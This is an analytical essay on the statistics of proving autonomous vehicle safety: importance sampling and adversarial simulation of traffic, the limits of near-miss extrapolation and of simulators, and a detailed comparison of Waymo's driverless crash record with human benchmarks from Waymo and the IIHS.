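Gottschalk and colleagues found correlations of about this size between pairs of neural networks that classified handwritten letters or small photographs. Pairs trained on the same images had correlations of 0.71 to 0.74. Training the two networks on separate images lowered the correlation to between 0.57 and 0.66, while using a different network architecture made almost no difference. Special training could bring the average correlation down to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate.

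These tasks were simple, and a camera and a radar may well fail more independently than two networks processing the same image. But the tester would still have to prove that the correlation between their failures is low enough, and the same authors calculated that this takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Extreme value analysis estimates the collision rate from near misses. The analyst chooses a measure of closeness, such as the smallest gap to another road user, and fits a curve to all the cases below some threshold. With the generalised Pareto distribution, a standard choice,

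collision rate = near-miss rate × [1 + ξd/σ]^(−1/ξ)

Here d is the gap at the threshold, σ describes how quickly closer encounters become rarer, and ξ sets the shape of the curve's tail. When ξ is zero, the second factor becomes e^(−d/σ).

Suppose a vehicle comes within 2 metres of another road user once every 1,000 miles, and σ is 0.25 metres. The estimated collision rate is one per 3 million miles if ξ is zero, one per 360,000 miles if ξ is 0.1, and one per 10 billion miles if ξ is −0.1. Estimating ξ to within 0.1 takes nearly 400 near misses, so a short record leaves the collision rate very uncertain.

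Betschinske and colleagues still find the method very promising. They cite studies by Åsljung and others that used much less driving than a standard test would need and predicted collision rates consistent with traffic statistics, although the results depended heavily on the chosen measure of closeness. The method also assumes that collisions are the extreme end of the same pattern as near misses. A vehicle that brakes early for every pedestrian it detects, but occasionally fails to detect one, could hit people without having had many near misses.

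### Simulating dangerous traffic and reweighting the results

Importance sampling keeps the crash as the event to count and changes the traffic around the vehicle. Let x stand for everything the surrounding traffic does during a simulated trip, and P(x) for its probability in natural traffic. I(x) is 1 if the vehicle crashes and 0 if it does not. The crash probability per trip is

p = Σ P(x) × I(x)

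Now suppose the simulator draws trips from a more dangerous distribution, q(x). Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

p = Σ q(x) × [P(x)/q(x)] × I(x)

This is the average of W(x) × I(x) over trips drawn from q, where the weight W(x) is P(x)/q(x). The tester adds up the weights of the trips that end in a crash and divides by the total number of trips. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals p, as long as q gives some probability to every trip that could end in a crash in natural traffic.

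For example, suppose another car cuts in dangerously on one trip in 10,000, and the autonomous vehicle crashes on a tenth of those trips. The true crash probability is 1 in 100,000. If the simulator includes a dangerous cut-in on half of all trips, each trip with a cut-in has a weight of 1/5,000. A thousand simulated trips then produce about 50 crashes, and the estimated crash probability is 50 × (1/5,000) / 1,000, which equals the true 1 in 100,000.

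Fewer runs are enough because the estimate varies less. In natural traffic, the relative variance of an estimate from n trips (its variance divided by p²) is (1/p − 1)/n. If all crashes have the same weight, that weight must be p/p_q, where p_q is the crash probability in the dangerous traffic, and the relative variance becomes (1/p_q − 1)/n. In the example, p_q is 5%, so estimating the crash probability to within 20% takes about 1,800 trips instead of 9.6 million.

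An unbiased estimate can still be too low in almost every test. Suppose the vehicle also crashes on one in 100,000 ordinary trips, for a reason the designers have not thought of, which doubles the true crash probability. About 900 of the 1,800 trips are ordinary, and more than 99% of the time none of them ends in a crash, so the estimate is about half the true value. In the remaining cases, a single crash with a weight of 2 pushes the estimate to over 50 times the true value, which is why the average is still correct.

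A developer could in principle apply the same reweighting to real driving by choosing difficult routes. Betschinske and colleagues found no study that had done so, and they doubt that anyone can describe real routes well enough to calculate the weights.

### The dense-learning experiment

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) tested importance sampling on a large scale. It built on *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021), which made occasional hostile changes to natural traffic. The 2023 paper replaced hand-written rules for those changes with a neural network.

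Most of the simulated cars behave like drivers in recorded traffic. At critical moments, the network sets the probability that one nearby car makes a hostile manoeuvre, such as cutting in. At each time step, the manoeuvre's natural probability is divided by its probability in the simulation, and the trip's weight is the product of these ratios.

The network is hard to train because most moments have no effect on whether the vehicle crashes. Feng and colleagues therefore discarded those moments, 99.8% of the total in their basic highway simulation, and trained on the rest. They call this dense learning and prove that it reduces the variance of the training signal while keeping it correct on average. The training penalised crashes that carried large weights, because large weights make the final estimate less stable.

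The next table gives the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence.

| Setting | Natural traffic | Trained hostile traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 400 metres of two-lane highway | 190 million tests | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulation, 25 km of three-lane highway | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulation, a German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
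| Real car, highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

In the first setting, the simulated vehicle crashed 1.58 times per 10 million tests in natural traffic, or about once every 1.6 million miles. In the hostile traffic it crashed 3.21 times per 1,000 tests, and reweighting those results gave an estimate consistent with the natural rate. The natural rate comes from only about 37 crashes in 234 million tests, so a bias of up to about a quarter of that rate could have gone undetected.

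Crashes were 20,000 times as frequent in the hostile traffic, but the speed-up was only 2,100-fold. With equal weights, about 9,300 tests would have been enough. The uneven weights therefore increased the number of tests about tenfold.

The real car, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving system Autoware, drove on two tracks in Michigan, surrounded by simulated cars. Feng and colleagues plot the car's crash rates but don't give the values. The test numbers for natural traffic imply about 1.2 crashes per million tests on the highway track and 1.4 on the urban one.

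Feng and colleagues achieved the very large speed-ups on the tracks with a simpler traffic model, because the detailed one would still have required around 10,000 laps. The simulator also sent the positions of the surrounding cars to the Lincoln by radio, so the tests covered how the car planned and carried out its manoeuvres, but not whether its sensors could detect other vehicles.

### From a crash rate to a safety assessment

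The Michigan researchers then developed the method into a proposal for independent safety testing. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) first described it in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. A revised version followed in October 2026. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains the method, and *Part II*, by the same authors, gives results for a newer version of Autoware.

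The first stage resembles a driving test and covers 14 skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in. The researchers grade each possible cut-in by how hard the vehicle would have to brake, compared with what human drivers do, and take more test cases from the harder grades. The vehicle attempts each case three times. If it collides even once, it fails the case, the skill and the whole stage.

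Autoware passed six of the 14 skills. It collided in 79% of cases where a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk. It also failed unprotected left turns, although it collided in fewer than 3% of those cases.

Liu and colleagues choose the cases to give 95% confidence in a pass. Unlike the confidence from a mileage test, this depends on assuming that a vehicle that handles one case will also handle similar ones. For cut-ins, Part I assumes zero probability of a hidden failure close to a passed case. Without that assumption, Autoware's 108 cut-in runs without a collision would rule out only collision probabilities above 2.7%, and only if the runs were independent.

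The second stage uses importance sampling to estimate a crash rate on a simulated city route. After about 3,500 laps, the estimate for Autoware was one crash every 332 miles, about 1,000 times the rate of human drivers in Michigan. The laps also revealed faults nobody had been looking for. In one case, the car got stuck in a small roundabout after another car edged into its path, and Autoware's developers fixed the problem.

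This vehicle crashed so often that importance sampling was hardly needed. An ordinary simulation would have measured its crash rate to within 30% in about 10,000 miles. The same precision would take about 10 million miles for a vehicle that crashes at the human rate, but the assessment does not include one.

The 2026 estimate is also about 500 times the crash rate implied by the 2023 track tests, even if each urban test in 2023 covered only a quarter of a mile. Both figures could be right, because the software version, route and traffic model all differed. But a regulator who saw only one figure would have a very different impression of Autoware depending on which one it was.

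On the real track, a Tesla Model 3 with Full Self-Driving 12.5.5 passed all ten cases it attempted, five with a dummy car and five with a dummy child. Liu and colleagues present this as showing that the method is feasible. The ten passes are limited evidence of safety, because they rule out only failure probabilities above 26% at 95% confidence.

### What a simulated mile is worth

A reweighted crash rate is correct for the simulated world, so its usefulness depends on how closely the simulation matches real traffic. Liu and colleagues' simulated human drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 for real drivers. The drivers' errors had been tuned to match real crash data, so this close agreement is weaker evidence of realism than it would be without that tuning. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, a paper on a similar traffic model, reports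 1.25 simulated crashes per 10,000 kilometres at one roundabout, compared with 1.21 in reality.

Both comparisons cover only human drivers interacting with each other, so they do not show how people behave around an autonomous vehicle or how well its sensors work. The simulations gave Autoware the true positions of nearby road users, so a version that often failed to detect pedestrians would have had the same crash rate. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest adding simulated sensor data.

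*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) divides the difference between a simulated and a real estimate into three parts: random error in the simulated sample, random error in the real sample, and the simulator's bias. Running more simulations reduces only the first.

In their example, a vehicle has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They require 95% confidence that the two rates differ by less than two percentage points, but these results give only 83%. Doubling the simulated runs raises this to 91%, and the simulator meets the requirement only after the developer improves it. A further 50,000 runs then give a near-miss rate between 2.7% and 3.0%, but that range applies only to the simulator. Because the real rate may differ from the simulated one by up to two points,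 it could be from about 0.7% to 5%.

Crashes are much harder to check this way. A sample of 500 real scenarios will almost certainly contain no crashes, so it cannot distinguish a good simulator from one that makes the vehicle look too safe. For a vehicle that crashed as often as human drivers do, checking the simulated rate of reported crashes to within 20% would take RAND's 51 million real miles, which the simulation was supposed to avoid. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this weakness of small real samples and propose combining them with evidence about how the simulator was built.

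Hazards missing from the simulator are a more basic problem. Importance sampling can make a rare situation common only if the traffic model gives it some probability. The 2023 experiment varied the road layout and the behaviour of other vehicles, but left weather, roadworks and other factors for later. If the missing hazards cause as many crashes as the simulated ones, the estimated crash rate will be half the true rate, however many simulations are run.

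Choosing dangerous scenarios by hand does not guarantee faster progress either. Suppose a vehicle's only fault causes a failure in one in 50 cases of one scenario type, and the developer runs 10,000 tests. Spreading them evenly over 100 types leaves a 13% chance of missing the fault, however common that type is in real driving. Sampling them at random from real driving would miss the fault 82% of the time if the type makes up 0.1% of driving, but would almost certainly find it if the type makes up 20%.

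Zhao and colleagues reach the same general conclusion by algebra, and add that finding more faults may not make a vehicle much safer. They cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. To estimate an overall failure probability from scenario results, the tester has to weight the failure probability in each type of scenario by that type's share of real driving. Those shares must come from data on real roads, and they change as roads and traffic change.

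Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce test driving, including all those above, and concluded that none can fully replace it. They call their ratings subjective, but they identify specific gaps. For example, replaying old recordings can test new software but not a new set of sensors, and researchers have not agreed how many scenarios are enough. Even if these problems are solved, Betschinske and colleagues expect some real driving to remain necessary, because testers need data from the road to check that their scenarios cover what happens there.

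## Waymo's 271 million driverless miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles on public roads with nobody in the driver's seat. This is almost exactly the distance required by RAND's zero-failure test for deaths. Waymo publishes the record on a web page it updates every few months. The miles come from Phoenix (92.1 million), the San Francisco Bay Area (82.4 million), Los Angeles (67.1 million), Austin (21.1 million) and Atlanta (8.6 million).

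### Observed and expected crashes

Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault and publishes its crash rates beside those of human drivers in the same areas. The counts in the next table are calculated from those rates. The expected number is how many crashes there would have been over the same miles at the human rate. The intervals are exact Poisson intervals that treat the human rate as known.

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
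|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Chance cannot explain Waymo's low number of injury crashes. A fleet with the human rate would average 1,024 injury crashes over the same distance, with a standard deviation of 32, so Waymo's 183 is 26 standard deviations below that average. A test plan of this length with a consumer's risk of 5% would have allowed up to about 970 injury crashes.

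A much shorter test would have been enough. For a vehicle with 82% fewer injury crashes, a plan that allows at most two crashes in 1.7 million miles has a consumer's risk of 5% and a producer's risk of about 10%. In the spring of 2026, Waymo's fleet drove that distance every three days.

The figure for serious injuries is less certain. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report records an incapacitating injury or a death, and it marks the crash as unknown if it has not obtained the report. If ten of the unknown crashes turned out to be serious, the total would be 13 and the reduction would be 78%.

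The reduction also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against 404 expected, and seven with pedestrians, against 93 expected. They had 88 rear-end collisions, only 48% fewer than the 169 expected, and these make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The Waymo was probably the car in front in many of them. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* examined 45 crashes from six months of 2025 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. The Waymo was stationary in 24 of them, and another vehicle hit it from behind in seven more.

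### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The expected numbers depend on the benchmark, which Waymo calculates in four steps:

1. Take police-reported crashes and total mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, leaving out freeways.
2. Count crashed vehicles instead of crashes, as Smith did in 2012.
3. Weight each part of a city by the share of Waymo's miles driven there, since dense districts have more crashes per mile.
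4. For injury crashes only, allow for those that nobody reports to the police. NHTSA puts the unreported share at 32%, so the reported rate is divided by 0.68, which raises it by 47%.

The fourth step, the correction for unreported crashes, is the easiest to question. The 32% share of injury crashes that go unreported is a national estimate from several sources, without a confidence interval, and Waymo acknowledges that the share may differ between cities. Leaving out the correction lowers the expected number of injury crashes to 696 and the reduction to 74%. If half of all injury crashes went unreported, the expected number would be 1,392 and the reduction 87%. The airbag comparison uses no correction and still gives an 82% reduction, which suggests that the correction does not explain the reduction in injury crashes.

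Waymo still cannot match the human crash rate to the hours its cars drive, because the human mileage data are annual averages. This matters because human crash rates are higher late at night. Sampling error in the human rate hardly matters, since the rate is based on billions of miles, but it is harder to decide which human miles to compare with.

### The Insurance Institute's count

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) removed from the automated record the crashes that a human driver would probably not have reported. They therefore avoided the underreporting correction, which adds unreported crashes to the human record. They work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US car insurers.

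The researchers removed duplicates from 1,692 reports that companies had filed with NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024, which left 977 incidents. They excluded those that happened off public roads, under manual control or without an actual crash, along with two that lacked a usable description. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, disregarding the vehicle's expensive sensors and company branding. The answer was yes or maybe for 159, and 64 of these involved a driverless Waymo.

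Over 49.96 million miles, Waymo's driverless cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million, excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

The human figure weights each city by its share of human driving, and Los Angeles accounts for 41% of the human miles but only 10% of Waymo's. Reweighting the human rates to match Waymo's mix of cities gives 3.84 crashes per million miles and a 67% reduction, so the choice of weights makes little difference.

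The judgement about reporting affects the result far more. Counting only the 25 driverless Waymo crashes rated a definite yes would make the reduction 88%. Counting all 372 of Waymo's driverless crashes in the sample, including the slightest contact, would put its rate 83% above the human rate. Teoh and colleagues cautiously counted every maybe as a yes. As a check, they looked for signs of police involvement in the reports and found them in 68% of the definite cases but only 16% of the excluded ones.

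In Austin, Waymo had 3.60 crashes per million miles, slightly more than the human rate of 3.48. The paper gives the difference as 3%, while the IIHS news release *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* gives 4%, which matches the unrounded figures. But Waymo had driven only 555,000 miles there and had two crashes, so the 95% interval runs from 87% below the human rate to 3.7 times that rate. Even if Waymo's true rate had been 68% below the human rate, it would have had a 13% chance of two or more crashes. Waymo has now driven 21 million miles in Austin and had 11 injury crashes, compared with about 68 expected from its own benchmark.

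### San Francisco and the choice of streets

The two sources differ more in their rates for human drivers than in their rates for Waymo. The next table gives injury crash rates in crashed vehicles per million miles. The first two columns of rates come from Waymo's data to June 2026, and the third comes from the police-reported crashes of 2021 to 2024 that Teoh and colleagues used.

| Area | Waymo | Human drivers, Waymo's benchmark | Human drivers, IIHS |
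|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.36 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.28 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.75 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 1.44 |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | not covered |

Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is more than five times the IIHS figure. The underreporting correction explains only part of the gap, because without it the benchmark would still be 4.56. Most of the rest is probably due to geography, since the IIHS area includes Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo's benchmark gives most weight to the streets where its cars drive most. San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but 54% of its expected injury crashes, so it has a large effect on the overall 82%.

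Waymo's approach is better in principle, since a car that drives in a dense city centre should not be compared with suburban traffic. Still, human crash rates in Waymo's benchmark vary by a factor of 3.4 between areas, while Waymo's own vary by a factor of only 1.7. Its cars may cope unusually well with streets that are hard for people, or the weighting may overstate how dangerous San Francisco's streets are for an ordinary driver, and the published rates are consistent with either explanation.

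Waymo still has fewer injury crashes in a comparison deliberately unfavourable to it, which leaves unreported crashes out of the human count but includes any alleged injury in Waymo's. Applying the IIHS human rates to Waymo's miles in the first four areas gives about 378 expected injury crashes, and Waymo had 176, a reduction of 53%. The interval of 79% to 85% in the first table allows for chance but not for the choice of benchmark, so it makes the 82% look more precise than it is. The evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers in these areas is much stronger than the evidence for the size of the difference.

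### Fatal crashes

At RAND's rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, average traffic would cause 3.0 deaths in 271.3 million miles. Even without a death, 271.3 million miles would fall just short of RAND's 275 million. But there were two fatal crashes in these areas by June 2026.

The first was in San Francisco in January 2025. According to Bigad Shaban of NBC Bay Area, a speeding vehicle hit a line of cars stopped at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a passenger in one of the other cars. The second was in Tempe, near Phoenix, that September. According to an NHTSA crash report, the Waymo slowed for a right turn and yielded to a pedestrian. A motorcyclist ran into the back of it, and less than a second later another vehicle struck the motorcyclist and drove off, according to the company's account in Boing Boing (2025).

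A third fatal crash happened in Dallas in August 2026, outside the five areas and after the period the data cover. Alvarez (2026) reports in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* that an SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him about 30 feet into the path of an empty Waymo that had slowed to about 5 mph. The law firm Reyes Law also counts three fatal crashes through August 2026, and found nothing to establish that a Waymo caused any of the deaths. The total may have risen since then, because on 16 November a speeding car hit a stopped Waymo in Phoenix and one person was taken to hospital with life-threatening injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*.

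All three crashes count if the definition requires only that the Waymo struck someone or was struck. RAND's rate is a poor match for that definition because it measures deaths, not vehicles in fatal crashes. The IIHS data are a better benchmark and show that human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion non-freeway miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles.

At that rate, a fleet would average 6.0 fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles, and the chance of two or fewer is 6.3%. The 95% interval for Waymo's rate runs from 96% below the human rate to 21% above it. This is evidence of fewer fatal crashes, but it falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The evidence would be weaker still if Waymo's streets were less deadly than the average for these areas. That is plausible, because nearly half of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted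 were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the crashes involving human drivers. If the right benchmark were half as high, the chance of two or fewer fatal crashes would be about 42%.

Waymo does not appear to have caused the fatal crashes its vehicles were in, but many human drivers in fatal crashes did not cause them either. If Waymo's crashes were left out for this reason, the benchmark would have to leave out those human cases too. If those cases were half of the benchmark's total, the expected number would fall to 3.0 and Waymo's count to zero. A count of zero would have a 5% probability, so the evidence would be about as strong as before.

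The 95% reduction in serious crashes does not necessarily apply to deaths. The San Francisco and Tempe crashes both meet the definition of a serious crash, so they are probably two of the three in Waymo's data. The two benchmarks imply that about one in ten serious crashes among human drivers is fatal. At that rate, at least two of three serious crashes would be fatal about 3% of the time. Three crashes are too few to support a firm conclusion, and missing police reports could explain the difference. Another possibility is that when a car avoids most ordinary crashes, the remaining ones may be mainly unusually violent crashes caused by reckless drivers. That would undermine Bishop's proposal to test crashes instead of deaths.

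Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to report a separate comparison for deaths. It points instead to simulations of reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results support the engineering case, but they have the usual limits of simulation.

### A record without a test plan

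Nobody set a required distance or a number of allowed failures before Waymo began driverless operation. The company publishes the data it has accumulated, and readers apply the statistics afterwards. The consumer's risk is undefined because nobody specified in advance which results would fail the test.

The omission is mostly harmless for injury crashes, because repeated looks at the data can turn a borderline result into a false pass but cannot produce a gap of 26 standard deviations. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a comparison of crash types, cites an early Waymo study that found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. The reduction was 82% at 170 million, 220 million and 271 million miles.

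For deaths, the result could depend on when the count stops. At the local rate of 2.2 per 100 million miles, a plan that allows two fatal crashes needs 286 million miles to hold the consumer's risk to 5%. At its spring pace, the fleet would have passed that distance in late July 2026. A supporter who stopped the count then could report 95% confidence that Waymo's rate was below the human one. A critic who waited until after the Dallas crash in August and counted it would have three fatal crashes and need 352 million miles. Both would be using the correct formula, and there would be no way to tell which of them was right without a plan written beforehand.

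The release notes from Waymo (2025) list revisions to both the data and the method, and Waymo (2026) added Atlanta to the comparison only in June 2026. Such changes can be improvements, and Waymo discloses them and provides files that let others repeat the calculation. In a formal test, though, Waymo would have had to settle each of them before anyone saw the results.

The vehicle has changed too. The 271 million miles pool every software and hardware version that Waymo has driven without a driver, although calculations by Zhao and colleagues show that an old version's miles may be weak evidence about a new one. Waymo pools them because smaller samples have less statistical power, but its fleet is now large enough that this is no longer necessary for injury crashes. The fleet drove about 51 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, over which human drivers would have had about 190 injury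 crashes, 11 serious ones and one fatal one. A single quarter therefore provides ample data for judging recent software on injuries, but is nearly useless for judging it on deaths.

Pooling can hide a recent decline in safety. If an update had doubled the injury rate for the whole of that quarter, the published reduction would have fallen only from 82% to about 79%.

Waymo treats the published record as a check after deployment. It decides whether to release a new version using a safety case and internal acceptance criteria, and the company says the comparison with human drivers is not meant to establish what is safe enough.

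### What an average crash rate leaves out

Waymo's crash rate leaves out dangerous failures that don't end in a crash. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a prompt to a remote assistant in Michigan, who answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. According to the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, six vehicles in all passed the bus and there was no crash. Austin's school district has reported several such incidents since the start of the school year. None of them counts toward the crash rate, though a similar failure could end with a car hitting a child. The Austin case also shows that Waymo's record depends on its remote staff as well as its software, because a mistake by staff can put a car in the wrong place as readily as a software fault can.

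DeLatte (2026) reports in *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* that an empty Waymo blocked emergency crews on their way to a fatal gas explosion at a Dallas apartment building, and a deputy constable had to drive it out of the way. Such a delay could cause a death without any collision.

Other failures are included in the count, but it doesn't show what kind they were. In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. The child reported minor injuries, and the crash became one of the 183. A crash caused by a fault that endangers children near schools counts the same as one in which a Waymo is hit from behind at a red light. Both federal safety agencies opened investigations into the Santa Monica crash, which suits a single event that may reveal a defect better than counting does.

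The average also applies only within the operating domain. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets because the company has driven too few freeway miles to compare. A fault that appears only on freeways, where speeds are highest, could leave every figure in the tables unchanged. None of the five areas has much snow, so the record doesn't show how the cars handle it either. Analysts raise a similar objection, noting that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). This doesn't weaken the comparison on those roads, since the human benchmark comes from the same places, but it means the 82% figure can't be applied elsewhere.

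Waymo announced a recall in 2026, according to Dallas Observer's *AI, take the wheel*. Recalls address individual defects, and a fleet can have a defect serious enough to recall and still have far fewer crashes than human drivers, so a low crash rate is no reason to postpone the repair.

### Empty cars, newer cars and other companies

Waymo's cars often travel empty, so they have no occupants to injure. Teoh and colleagues counted 64 crashes. Of the 31 that involved an empty Waymo, 25 damaged only property, compared with 18 of the 33 that involved an occupied one. They accept that empty cars are one reason for the lower injury rate. This cannot be the main reason, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and airbag crashes fell by the same 82%.

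Waymo's cars are also newer than most, and newer cars have better brakes and more warning systems. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Bodily-injury claims were 92% lower than for all human drivers and 90% lower than for people driving the latest generation of cars, so the age of the car explains very little of the difference.

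A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be more demanding, but nobody knows how many miles drunk people drive. Teoh and colleagues consider both benchmarks legitimate and add that having a lower crash rate than human drivers does not by itself make a deployment safe.

They also warn that extra robotaxi traffic could reduce or reverse the benefit to the public. Waymo replies that total driving would have to rise by more than 80%, which understates its own case. If its cars have 18% of human drivers' injury rate, they would have to drive 5.6 miles for every human mile they replace before injury crashes increased.

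More basically, the results depend on Waymo's own mileage figures. The law requires companies to report crashes, but no national rule requires them to report how far they drive, and the IIHS study uses the same published distances as Waymo does. Waymo's rate in that study would match the human rate only if its cars had driven 16 million miles instead of 50 million.

Zipper (2026) concludes in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* that we don't know. That conclusion is hard to defend for Waymo's injury crashes on the streets where it operates. It is still fair for deaths, and for autonomous vehicles as a class, because other companies publish little or no mileage. For example, Teoh and colleagues found 41 crashes serious enough to report among Cruise's driverless cars, but we can't calculate a crash rate without knowing how many miles those cars drove.

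A small fleet could still show a good deal about its safety if it disclosed its mileage. A zero-failure test against the IIHS rate of 4.06 crashes per million miles takes about 740,000 driverless miles. The same test takes 14 million miles against Waymo's benchmark for serious injuries and 136 million against the local rate of fatal crashes.
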